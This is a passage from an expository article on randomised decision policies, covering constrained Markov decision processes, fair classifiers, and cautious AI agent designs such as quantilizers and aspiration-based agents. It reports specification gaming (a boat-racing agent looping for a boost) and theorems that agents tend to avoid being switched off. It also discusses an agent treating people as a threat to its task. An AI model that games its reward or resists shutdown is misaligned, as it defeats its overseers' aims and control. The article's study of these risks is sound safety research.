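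Both ways of drawing lots give the same expected results, but individual runs differ. If the company draws lots only once, it has either no breakdowns or one every ten days, which is twice the cap. If it draws lots each time it finds the engine worn, it will almost surely have about one breakdown every 20 days in the long run. A company that wants its actual breakdown rate to respect the cap, and not just its expected rate, has to draw lots each time.

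The difference also explains why these short lists are enough even though the equivalent mixture in Kuhn's theorem can need uncountably many plans. Denardo and colleagues point out that a few memoryless policies can match the expected discounted number of times each action is taken in each state without matching the probability of each history. Every expected total reward depends only on those expected numbers, so the short list is enough for balance on average, but balance in every run can depend on the rest of the history.

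### When the odds have no best value

These limits apply to the best policy, but sometimes no best policy exists. In the earlier example from Rodriguez-Soto, with a bonus for any positive result on the first objective, no policy was optimal even though the score was strictly increasing in both results. The decision-maker still needs only two policies to get as close as they like to the score's upper limit.

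A continuous aggregation function avoids the problem. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable set is bounded and includes its edges, and a continuous function always reaches a maximum on such a set. With more general objectives, the set may lack some of its edges, so Main and Randour look for conditions under which it includes them. One of their results covers bounded objectives that vary continuously with the run. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is one example, because events in the distant future make little difference to it.

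Continuity alone doesn't determine whether the best policy is random. Rodriguez-Soto also identifies scores that never require a lottery. If the score is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum, such as $e^{2x+y}$, it ranks policies exactly as the weighted sum does, and some deterministic policy without memory is best from every state. The need for a lottery therefore depends on whether the points with equal scores form curves or straight lines, not on whether the formula itself is curved.

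### Taking turns

A decision-maker who faces the same choice repeatedly can replace the lottery with a timetable. In their version of White's example, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), Roijers and colleagues let the decision-maker choose at every step forever and discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Alternating between the first two actions, starting with the first, gives discounted totals of

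$$\left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right).$$

Always taking the compromise gives $1/(1-\gamma)$ on both objectives. Alternation, which involves no chance, always does better than this on the first objective. It also does better on the second when $3\gamma>1+\gamma$, that is, when $\gamma>0.5$.

The table shows all totals multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which turns them into averages per step. On this scale, the compromise always gets (1, 1) and the even lottery gets expected results of (1.5, 1.5).

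| Discount factor | Alternate | First action once, then always the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (2.31, 0.69) | (2.10, 0.90) |
| 0.4 | (2.14, 0.86) | (1.80, 1.20) |
| 0.5 | (2.00, 1.00) | (1.50, 1.50) |
| 0.6 | (1.88, 1.13) | (1.20, 1.80) |
| 0.9 | (1.58, 1.42) | (0.30, 2.70) |

The threshold of 0.5 is for alternation, and other timetables can work at a lower $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.4$, for example, taking the first action once and the second from then on beats the compromise. If $\gamma$ is below 1/3, no timetable does, because whichever specialised action comes first, too little weight remains to bring the other objective up to the level the compromise gives it.

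A timetable can also reproduce uneven odds. At $\gamma=0.5$ the steps carry weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. To give the first action a total weight of 5/8, the decision-maker takes it at the first and third steps and takes the second action at all other steps. Every share between 0 and 1 has a binary expansion, so some timetable matches it exactly. This also holds for any larger discount factor, because the later steps together always weigh at least as much as the current one. For a smaller factor, no timetable can give the first action a share between $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$.

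One toss is enough to fill this gap. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, the first step carries three quarters of the total weight. A decision-maker who wants to give the first action a share of 0.7 can take it with probability 0.6 at the first step and with certainty afterwards, for an expected share of $0.75\times0.6+0.25=0.7$. Feinberg and Shwartz prove that discounted problems with caps always have an optimal policy that randomises only during a limited number of opening steps and then follows a deterministic rule without memory. The total number of extra actions used in the opening is at most the number of caps. A policy that uses the same probabilities forever may have to randomise infinitely often.

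Ross shows that a round-robin policy, which takes actions in turn, is optimal when there is a single cap on a long-run average. The bus company could service the engine on every fourth morning that it is worn. This would require a counter but no random choices, and the averages would be the same as under the randomised policy. Ross also conjectured that a "steering" policy would work. Such a policy depends on the whole past but needs hardly more storage than a deterministic policy. For example, the bus company could service a worn engine whenever the breakdowns so far exceed the cap, and run the bus otherwise.

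An algorithm needs a clock or a memory to follow a timetable, and many learning algorithms have neither. Roijers and colleagues explain that such algorithms usually estimate how good each action is in each state and choose the best one. In an endless process, that method can't alternate between actions, because the state and the estimates are the same at every step. A timetable is also no use to someone who faces a choice only once, or whose opponent can read it.

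### Irrelevant details as dice

Even a one-off choice can be made without a randomising device if the decision-maker observes something that varies enough. A commuter who takes the train whenever the kitchen clock shows an even number of seconds follows a deterministic policy, with the clock reading supplying the randomness.

In 1951 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that a deterministic rule can replace any randomised one under certain conditions. Suppose a statistician sees a measurement and must choose among finitely many actions. The measurement comes from one of finitely many probability distributions, and the statistician doesn't know which. If no single value has a positive probability under any of these distributions, every randomised rule has a deterministic counterpart. Under each distribution, the two rules choose each action with the same probability, so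 they have the same expected loss.

The result isn't obvious, because the measurement carries information about which distribution is true. Suppose the measurement lies between 0 and 1, and either all values are equally likely or larger values are more likely, with density $2x$. The statistician wants to choose action A half the time in both cases. Choosing A when the measurement is below one half fails, because this happens with probability 1/2 under the first distribution but only 1/4 under the second. Choosing A when the measurement is between one quarter and three quarters works, because this happens with probability 1/2 under the first distribution and $(3/4)^2-(1/4)^2=1/2$ under the second.

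Coarse information isn't enough, because a fixed rule based on three equally likely weather reports can choose A with probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but not 1/2. The information also has to be private if anyone would exploit a predictable choice. Like the coin, such a rule balances the objectives only on average, because each measurement still leads to one action or the other.

### Randomised classifiers

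A practical version of the same problem arises in machine learning. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into those to accept and those to reject. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a fairness requirement called equalised odds. In lending, it requires every group to have the same chance of acceptance among applicants who would repay, and likewise among those who would default.

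Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score in whole points and accepts those above a cutoff. In the first group, one cutoff accepts 70 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default. In the second group, the score is less accurate. One cutoff accepts 60 and 10 per cent, and the next cutoff down accepts 80 and 30 per cent. Neither matches the first group, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives exactly 70 and 20 per cent. The coin affects only applicants whose scores fall between the two cutoffs, because those above the stricter one are always accepted and those below the more lenient one are always rejected.

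Hardt and colleagues' method uses the same construction in general. Each cutoff gives a pair of acceptance rates, lotteries between cutoffs give the other pairs in the convex hull, and the lender looks for a pair that lies in every group's hull. A lottery can be necessary even when the score is very finely graded, because the lender may have to give a group with a more accurate score worse rates than its cutoffs would.

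Many lenders would rather not decide applications at random, because two people with the same record could get different answers and a rejected applicant could apply again. In 2019, Andrew Cotter and colleagues studied how closely a deterministic classifier can approximate a randomised one. One method uses a hash, a fixed function that turns the details of an application into a number that looks random. The lender accepts a borderline application if its hash falls in the lower half of the range, so the same application always gets the same answer.

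As with the 1951 theorem, this works only if the details vary enough. If a thousand borderline applicants fill in the form identically, the hash accepts all of them or none. With 400 distinct borderline applications, an ideal hash accepts half on average, but the share typically differs from that by about 2.5 percentage points. Applicants can also easily abuse the hash by changing a trivial detail, such as the spelling of a street name, to get another chance, unless the lender removes such details first. The decisions also remain arbitrary, because two nearly identical people may still get opposite answers for a reason that neither could defend.

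### The price of banning lotteries

Some decision-makers rule out chance, as a doctor might when choosing a treatment. For a single choice, this ban can cause a large loss. The workshop with a cap on average harm had an expected output of 5.5 with a lottery and 4 without one. When the only options are A and B and the score is the product, the ban reduces the score from 0.25 to zero. For repeated choices, the loss is often small or nil if the decision-maker can follow a timetable, but banning memory as well as lotteries brings back the full loss.

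Banning lotteries also makes planning harder. A planner that can use lotteries needs only the policies at the corners. Roijers and colleagues observe that without lotteries, the planner has to find every Pareto-optimal value vector, including those of compromises that lie below the line between two corners and of timetables that depend on the step or the history. They conclude that a planner needs the whole set only in this setting.

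Eugene Feinberg showed in 2000 that finding the best deterministic policy without memory under caps is NP-hard. No known method solves all such problems in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. His proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, in which a courier has a map of $n$ towns with some roads between them and wants a tour that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start.

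A simple version of the argument treats the towns as states and the roads as actions. Under a deterministic policy without memory, the courier either returns to the start after some number of steps $L$, and then repeats the same loop forever, or never returns. In the first case, the discounted number of visits to the starting town is

$$1+\gamma^L+\gamma^{2L}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^L}.$$

If this number must be exactly $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, only a loop of $n$ steps will do, and such a loop visits every town. A planner who could always find a suitable deterministic policy, or show that none exists, could therefore solve the puzzle.

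A lottery can meet the requirement without using a tour. With four towns and $\gamma=1/2$, the required number is 16/15. Suppose the courier can either shuttle between the start and a neighbouring town, which gives 4/3, or leave and never come back, which gives 1. Choosing the shuttle with probability 1/5 gives an expected number of 16/15. The linear programme finds such odds easily, but they don't show whether a tour exists.

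Finding a good deterministic policy is easier if a small error is acceptable. In 2024, Jeremy McMahan gave an approximation method for processes that last a fixed number of steps. At every state, it computes the smallest cost at which the policy can still achieve a given value, rather than the best value within a given budget. It rounds the values to a grid to limit the number of these calculations. The resulting deterministic policy has a value close to that of the best deterministic one, and the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. However, the method can't recover the value that only a randomised policy would have provided.

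### What learning algorithms gain from memory and chance

Memory and lotteries can partly replace each other in theory, and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) compares them in practice. Its aggregation function, the generalised Gini welfare function, sorts the results from worst to best and adds them up with decreasing weights, so the worst-served objective counts most. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1) each score 0.2, while the even lottery's expected results, (0.5, 0.5), score 0.5.

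They prove that some randomised policy scores at least as high as every deterministic one, and that some history-dependent policy scores at least as high as every policy without memory. These results alone don't show that randomness or memory improves the score, because randomised policies include deterministic ones and history-dependent policies include those without memory. The example with A and B shows that a lottery can score higher than any deterministic policy. To show that memory can also help, they use an example like the earlier one for Nash welfare, in which the agent picks the better action only if it counts past rewards.

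They then trained three versions of a learning algorithm. The first is deterministic and ignores past rewards, the second is deterministic and keeps track of them, and the third keeps track of them and also chooses actions at random. The three simulated test problems were protecting both sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource on a grid, and choosing advertisements for seven products.

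The table shows the hypervolume of the policies each version found. This is the size of the region between a worst-case reference point and the results the policies achieve, so it increases with better results and a wider range of trade-offs. The last column gives the best result from three older methods. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Problem | No memory, no lottery | Memory only | Memory and lottery | Best older method |
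|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otters and abalone (ten thousands) | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 2.82 ± 0.03 |
| Resources (hundred thousands) | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 17.51 ± 3.73 |
| Advertisements (billions) | 10.45 ± 2.40 | 10.51 ± 2.42 | 10.62 ± 2.45 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |

Adding the lottery to the version with memory raised the hypervolume by 24 per cent in the otter and abalone problem and by 20 per cent in the resource problem. The gain in the advertisement problem was 1 per cent, far smaller than the margin of error. In the otter and abalone problem, an older method did almost as well as the version with a lottery.

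Hypervolume doesn't measure fairness, but Siddique and colleagues report that the version with a lottery also had the highest welfare scores in the first two problems. In the resource problem, its results were less even than those of the other new versions, but it made up for this by collecting more in total.

The experiments don't show how much randomisation helps by itself, because no version randomised without also using memory. Testing such a version would be the most informative comparison for balance on average, since in a finite problem a randomised policy without memory can match the expected results of any policy with memory. The third version also samples actions according to their estimated values instead of calculating the odds from a linear programme. Siddique and colleagues say this sampling also leads to more balanced exploration, so some of the gain may come from better learning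 rather than from randomisation in the finished policy.

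## Which designs for cautious AI agents choose at random, and why?

An AI agent that maximises a badly specified reward can score highly without doing what its designer wanted. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) recalls an agent trained on the boat-racing game Coastrunners that kept circling to hit the same boost instead of finishing the race. Researchers have therefore designed more cautious agents, including three kinds whose design can require the agent to choose at random. An aspiration-based agent aims for a target instead of a maximum. A quantilizer imitates the better part of some trusted behaviour. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward under limits on expected harm.

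### Aiming for a target

Suppose an aspiration-based agent is asked for 4 apples and has two actions, one that yields 2 apples and another that yields 8. If it takes the second with probability $p$, the expected number of apples is $2+6p$, so it should set $p$ to 1/3. The agent randomises because no single action yields exactly the number requested. If some action yielded 4 apples, the agent could take that action every time.

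*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* extends this step to a chain of decisions. The agent first works out the lowest and highest totals it could expect from each state and after each action. Then, in every state, it does the following:

1. For each action, it finds the value in that action's range that is closest to the current target.
2. It picks one action whose value is at or below the target and one whose value is at or above it.
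3. It draws between them, with odds that make the average equal the target.
4. When it sees where the action has led, it sets a new target. If the action's value was a quarter of the way along that action's range, the new target is a quarter of the way along the new state's range.

For example, a shopping agent can stay at home, walk to a market, or take public transport, which gets there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy 3 or 6 apples. The expected number of apples ranges from 3 to 6 if it walks and from 2 to 4 if it takes public transport, and is 0 if it stays at home. Suppose the target is an expected 2.5 apples. If the agent picks staying at home and walking as its two actions, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys 3 apples.

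If it considers public transport instead, it needs no lottery yet, because its target of 2.5 lies between 2 and 4. The target is a quarter of the way along that range, so if the agent reaches the market, its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. It then buys 6 apples with probability 1/4 and 3 otherwise. Since it reaches the market two times in three, the expected number of apples is still 2.5.

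If the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is within range at the start, the expected total always equals the target. The lottery in step 3 is set up so that they stay equal. Step 4 also keeps them equal, because each end of an action's range is the action's immediate yield plus the average of the corresponding ends of the ranges that may follow. The same is true of any point between the ends, such as the point a quarter of the way along.

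A cruder method with the same guarantee is to choose at random once, at the start, between the policy with the highest expected total and the policy with the lowest. But with this method, an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The step-by-step algorithm allows moderate actions, although it doesn't require the agent to choose them.

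### Several measures at once

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, let the target cover several measures. Their example is an order for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, at no more than one euro each. The target is a set of acceptable combinations of oranges, apples and money, and the agent's expected totals must fall within that set.

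The achievable set is a range with two ends when there is one measure, but it can have a vast number of corners when there are $d$ measures, so Dima and colleagues replace it with a simplex that fits inside it. A simplex is the simplest solid shape in $d$ dimensions and has $d+1$ corners, so with two measures it is a triangle. Each corner of the simplex is the value vector of a deterministic reference policy. Any point in a simplex is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way, and the agent uses those weights to pass its target forward.

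Suppose the agent is equally likely to arrive at either of two markets, and its three reference policies are to buy nothing, to buy only oranges and to buy only apples. The table gives the expected numbers of oranges and apples.

| | Buy nothing | Only oranges | Only apples | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before setting out | (0, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | (2, 1) |
| At the first market | (0, 0) | (8, 0) | (0, 4) | (2.67, 0.67) |
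| At the second market | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 8) | (1.33, 1.33) |

The target (2, 1) gives a weight of 1/3 to buying only oranges, 1/6 to buying only apples and 1/2 to buying nothing. The agent applies these weights at whichever market it reaches, and the two new targets average (2, 1). When the target is a set, the agent moves a copy of it to the new place and shrinks the copy until it fits inside the new simplex.

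To choose an action, the agent first picks one candidate freely from all its available actions, then another in the direction of each corner. A linear programme gives the free candidate the highest probability it can while using the others to keep the average inside the target set. A wider target can allow the free candidate a higher probability. For example, if two actions are worth 2 and 8 and the average must be exactly 4, the agent can take the action worth 8 one time in three. If any average from 3 to 5 is acceptable, it can take that action up to half the time.

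The time per decision grows linearly with the number of actions and polynomially with the number of measures, and doesn't depend on the number of states. Preparing a reference policy takes one backward pass through all the possible transitions. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how many policies the agent must try before it finds $d+1$ whose simplex contains the target, but their experiments on random tree-shaped problems suggest that the number grows linearly with $d$. If the candidates lay in random directions from the target, the average would be $2d+1$. The algorithm assumes that the agent knows the probability of every transition and can never return to a state it has left.

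### Using the freedom that is left

Usually only one or a few policies maximise a reward, but many can meet a target. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent use this freedom to be careful, for example by favouring actions that keep the variation in its results low or that resemble a default policy learned from people.

They also propose a measure called disordering potential, the greatest unpredictability (measured as entropy) that the agent could cause from a given state if it tried or malfunctioned. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different courses of action still open to the agent. An agent that prefers low values will avoid states that leave it a very wide range of options.

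The agent shouldn't simply choose the action with the best safety score, because that would bring back the extreme optimisation the design is meant to avoid. Dima and colleagues recommend a softer rule that makes actions with worse safety scores exponentially less likely. They also think that choosing at random among adequate actions can itself make the agent safer, since a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. In this design, the agent doesn't need to randomise to meet its target.

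Simple safety rules meant to prevent extreme actions can lead to them when the agent looks only one step ahead. Members of the same research project imagined an agent that has a week to end up with 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. If it keeps its target as close as possible to the middle of the range still open to it, it picks 6, 6 and 2 apples on the first three days and then stops. If it instead keeps each day's change as small as possible, it does nothing for four days, then picks 2, 6 and 6.

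### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and draws an action at random from that part. When $q$ is 1, it imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions a person might take.

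Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything below the cutoff and scales up the rest by $1/q$, so $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$ for every action. If each action also has a hidden cost $c(a)$, which is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)c(a) \le \frac1q\sum_a D(a)c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution, even though the quantilizer uses no information about the costs. Suppose the trusted distribution contains 100 equally likely plans, and the plan with the highest utility has a hidden cost of 50 while the others have none. The expected cost is 0.5 for the trusted distribution, 5 for a quantilizer with $q=0.1$, and 50 for a maximiser.

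A smaller $q$ raises both the expected utility and the possible cost. The next table is for a trusted distribution whose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and whose expected hidden cost is at most 0.5.

| $q$ | Expected utility | Highest expected cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

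The guaranteed result is $100-50q-0.5/q$, which is largest at $q=0.1$. If the trusted distribution's hidden cost could be as high as 50, the best choice would be $q=1$, which is plain imitation.

### A separate limit for every cost function

Because the cost function is hidden, a cautious designer may want a limit that holds whatever it is. Suppose the designer knows only that the trusted distribution's expected cost is at most $k$, and wants the agent's expected cost to be at most $k/q$ for every cost function consistent with that. Each of the infinitely many possible cost functions is then a separate objective with its own cap.

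These caps reduce to one for each action. The agent picks action $a$ with probability $S(a)$, compared with $D(a)$ under the trusted distribution. The worst cost function puts the whole cost on the action with the largest ratio $S(a)/D(a)$. The cost of that action can be as high as $k/D(a)$, so the agent's expected cost can reach $kS(a)/D(a)$. The limit therefore holds for every cost function exactly when $S(a)\le D(a)/q$ for every action.

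A quantilizer maximises expected utility under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. With 100 equally likely plans and $q=0.1$, no plan may have a probability above 10 per cent, so the agent must randomise over at least ten plans. A single cap on average harm, by contrast, never requires mixing more than two policies.

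A rule that always chooses one action can do very badly by this standard. When there is a continuum of actions, each has zero probability under the trusted distribution, so a single action could have an unlimited cost without raising that distribution's expected cost. *When to use quantilization* points out that agents that maximise a weighted sum of utility and resemblance to human behaviour have the same problem, because they also tend to choose one fixed action.

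The proof assumes that hidden effects are costs. Carey shows that if they can also be arbitrarily good, a quantilizer with $q$ below 1 has no guarantee. An enormous hidden benefit from an action the quantilizer has dropped could offset an enormous hidden loss from one it favours, so the trusted distribution would still look harmless. Only exact imitation of that distribution avoids this problem. If losses are limited but benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either maximising or imitating, never from anything in between.

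### Does it work in practice?

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's reward differed from the real aim. In the first, the agent controlled a hopping robot and received a reward for leaning forward, but the real aim was to stay upright and travel. In the second, it had to drive a car out of a valley but received a reward for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the designer didn't want.

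The quantilizers did better than an ordinary reinforcement learner, which exploited the flawed reward in all three tasks. The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also did much better on the hopping task than an agent that only imitated the human demonstrations, but larger values of $q$ barely helped there, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. The theory also gives a guarantee only for the pinball game, where the hidden effects can't be positive, and that isn't the task where quantilizers did best.

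*Explained simply quantilizers* suggests an approximate version that would suit language models. A model trained only to predict human text serves as the trusted distribution, and the developer samples $N$ answers from it and keeps the best. The cost bound still holds exactly, with $N$ in place of $1/q$, because an answer can be chosen only if it is among the $N$ samples, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times its probability under the model. The average utility is a little lower than a true quantilizer's. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of ten samples averages about 91, compared with 95 for a quantilizer with $q=0.1$.

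Critics doubt that quantilizers offer much benefit. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it needs a lot of computation for a modest advantage. The bound is consistent with the claim about danger, since it allows expected harm to grow in proportion to how strongly the quantilizer selects among actions.

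Repeated use can also weaken a quantilizer's guarantee. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ that draws afresh every day for ten days can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as the trusted distribution does. If each day's harm is separate, the total expected harm is still at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. But this bound fails when harm comes from a combination of actions that are each harmless alone. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to Markov decision processes by assuming that the unknown harm is a penalty in the reward for each step. Under this assumption, at least one optimal policy needs no memory of past actions.

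### Limits on expected harm

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises an ordinary reward subject to caps on expected costs. It leads to random choice for the same reason as in the workshop example with a cap on average harm, where the fast method breaks the cap and the slow one leaves some of the allowance unused, so the best policy mixes the two.

A common way to train such an agent is the multiplier method. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a charge for each unit of cost. The developer trains a policy to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, then adjusts the charge and repeats. The new charge is

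$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\text{cost}-\text{cap})\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The charge goes up when the policy breaks the cap and down when it has allowance to spare.

In the workshop, the fast method causes 1 unit of harm per job against a cap of 0.25, and the slow method becomes better once the charge exceeds 6. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the charge starts at 5.85.

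| Round | Charge | Best policy | Harm above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.85 | Always fast | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6.60 | Always slow | −0.25 |
| 3 | 6.35 | Always slow | −0.25 |
| 4 | 6.10 | Always slow | −0.25 |
| 5 | 5.85 | Always fast | 0.75 |

The policy never stops changing. If the developer stops after round 5 and keeps the latest policy, the workshop will exceed the cap. But in the long run, the policy uses the fast method in one round out of four. A developer who keeps the policies from all the rounds and draws one at random will therefore get close to the best odds possible under the cap.

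Averaging works in general, and the proof needs only the rule for the charge. Let $r_t$ and $c_t$ be the expected reward and cost of the policy from round $t$, let $b$ be the cap, and let $V^*$ be the best expected reward that any policy can achieve under the cap. In each round the policy is the best one at the current charge, so it scores at least as well as the best policy that obeys the cap:

$$r_t-\lambda_t(c_t-b)\ge V^*.$$

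If the charge starts at $\lambda_1$ and no $c_t$ differs from the cap by more than $G$, adding up these inequalities over $T$ rounds and using the rule for the charge gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t r_t \ge V^*-\frac{\lambda_1^2}{2\eta T}-\frac{\eta G^2}{2},$$
$$\frac1T\sum_t c_t \le b+\frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta T}.$$

The average policy is therefore nearly optimal and nearly obeys the cap if the adjustments are small, there are many rounds and the charge stays bounded. If $\eta$ is $1/\sqrt T$, both errors shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, so reducing them to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Dima and colleagues note that an earlier learning method for convex target sets appears to need up to the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ training passes. If their conjecture is right, their own design would need a number of passes proportional to $d$.

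The developer must average what the policies do, not the parameters of the neural networks that carry them out. Training a single randomised policy gradually doesn't remove the oscillation either. In the workshop, if small steps raise $p$ when the charge is below 6 and raise the charge when $p$ is above 0.25, the pair circles around the right answer. In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel damped such swings by making the charge also respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing.

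In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues applied the multiplier method to a language model, with one learned score for helpfulness and another for harm. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for straying from the starting model, and the penalty changes the problem. Suppose the workshop starts by using each method half the time and pays $\beta$ for each unit of divergence from those odds (measured as relative entropy). The best policy then satisfies

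$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{(6-\lambda)/\beta}.$$

Every charge now has exactly one best policy, and that policy is randomised. With $\beta=1$, a charge of about 7.1 makes $p$ equal to 0.25, so if the charge converges to that value, the last policy can meet the cap without averaging.

### Random metrics

The designs so far randomise the agent's actions. David Manheim has argued that the people who evaluate an agent can also benefit from choosing at random which metric will count. Cheating may then take more effort than doing the job properly.

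Suppose a school pays a teacher 10 for doing well on a metric. Honest teaching costs the teacher 4 in effort and produces good results on every metric, while faking a good result on one metric costs 1. If the teacher knows which metric will count, faking it nets 9 and honest teaching nets 6. If the school picks one of five metrics at random after the work is done, faking one metric nets 1 on average and faking all five nets 5, so honest teaching is best.

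If a teacher cares only about average pay, the school could create the same incentives by measuring all five metrics and paying 2 for each good result. Manheim expects that a problem that can be solved by choosing randomly among metrics can usually be solved by weighting them, and vice versa. The practical advantage of the draw is that the school measures only one thing. The draw doesn't work if the teacher learns in advance which metric was drawn, or if all the metrics are badly wrong.

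Another participant in the same discussion objected that mixing possible goals doesn't push an agent to serve all of them. An agent that gives a probability of one half each to the goals of making paperclips and making staples may make only paperclips. Multiplying the two scores would prevent this, as it does for A and B.

### The tendency to seek power

Many researchers fear that a maximiser would resist being switched off, because staying on lets it reach more outcomes and its goal is likely to favour one of them. In 2022, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved that decision rules that don't maximise can have the same tendency.

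Adapting their example, suppose an agent can let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and reach either of two others. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. A maximiser favours staying on in four of the six cases. So do an agent that minimises utility and one that chooses at random but makes better outcomes exponentially more likely. A satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to stay on in two cases and equally likely to stay on or be switched off in the other four, so it never favours being switched off.

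In general, if staying on offers $n$ copies of what switching off offers, at least $n$ times as many assignments favour staying on as favour switching off. The satisficer's random choice itself produces this tendency. If ten outcomes are good enough and nine of them require the agent to be on, choosing among the ten with equal probability keeps it on nine times out of ten.

The theorem counts possible goals and doesn't predict which ones developers will choose. Its result for quantilizers assumes a trusted distribution that treats all outcomes alike. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's design, had already noted that if people almost never try to seize resources, the trusted distribution gives such plans very little probability. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance under that distribution has at most a 1-in-100,000 chance under a quantilizer with $q=0.1$. MIRI gives a similar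 answer to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, since a person would rarely do that. In both cases, the protection depends on the quality of the trusted distribution.

The designers of aspiration-based agents accept that randomness alone isn't enough, because harmful ways of meeting a target may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. The theorem covers any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, although the designers suspect that it assumes a uniform draw. They may be right to doubt that it covers their design, because an agent that also considers how much power each option would give it doesn't follow such a rule. They still need a good measure of power, and some candidates, such as counting all the states an agent could reach, may take too long to compute.

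A modest target can also lead to conflict with people. One critic pointed out that an agent asked for only a few trillion paperclips might still treat people as a threat to its task, because they could switch it off. The designers agreed and said that an agent should refuse a task that conflicts with other people's goals. They describe aspirations as a possible part of a safe system rather than a complete plan for one.

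## When does randomising make a decision rule less safe?

Randomising makes a decision rule less safe when it can select an option that nobody would accept if they knew it had been selected. A limit on average harm doesn't rule out such options. Suppose a delivery company allows its driverless vans an average of one crash per 1,000 trips. It has a careful driving policy that never crashes and a faster, reckless one that crashes on one trip in ten. The company can use the reckless policy on 1 per cent of trips and still meet the limit, because $0.01\times0.1=0.001$.

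Before each trip, the randomised policy puts people at the same risk as a single policy that crashes once in 1,000 trips. But once the draw has selected the reckless policy, the company knows that this trip has a one-in-ten chance of a crash and could still cancel it. If the company draws once for each van instead of once for each trip, one van in a hundred drives recklessly on every trip. Such a van has a 65 per cent chance of crashing within ten trips, although the fleet's average risk per trip hasn't changed.

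Some learning algorithms rely on this kind of mixture. The one in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) chooses at random between a policy known to be safe and a promising one whose costs are still uncertain. It sets the odds pessimistically, so that the expected cost is very likely to stay within the limit. For example, if the safe policy costs 0.2 per run, the other might cost up to 1 and the limit is 0.5, the algorithm can choose the uncertain policy with probability at most 3/8. Each run that uses the uncertain policy could still cost twice the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defines safety as a limit on expected cost, and notes that this doesn't guarantee that every run stays within the limit.

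A fixed rule can also hide bad runs behind a good average. Vamplew and colleagues discuss a planner who must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time at the lowest expected cost. Setting out costs 1, and chance then puts the planner in one of two situations:

- With probability 0.2, the planner can pay 50 for certain success or 10 for a 50 per cent chance.
- With probability 0.8, the planner can pay 30 for a 75 per cent chance or pay nothing and fail.

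Among fixed rules that meet the target, the one with the lowest expected cost spends 10 in the rarer situation and 30 in the more common one. It costs 27 on average and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but only half the time in the rarer situation. A lottery can reduce the expected cost to 23 by also giving up one time in six in the more common situation. Banning lotteries would stop the planner from giving up at random, but it wouldn't help in the rarer situation.

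### Limits that look beyond the average

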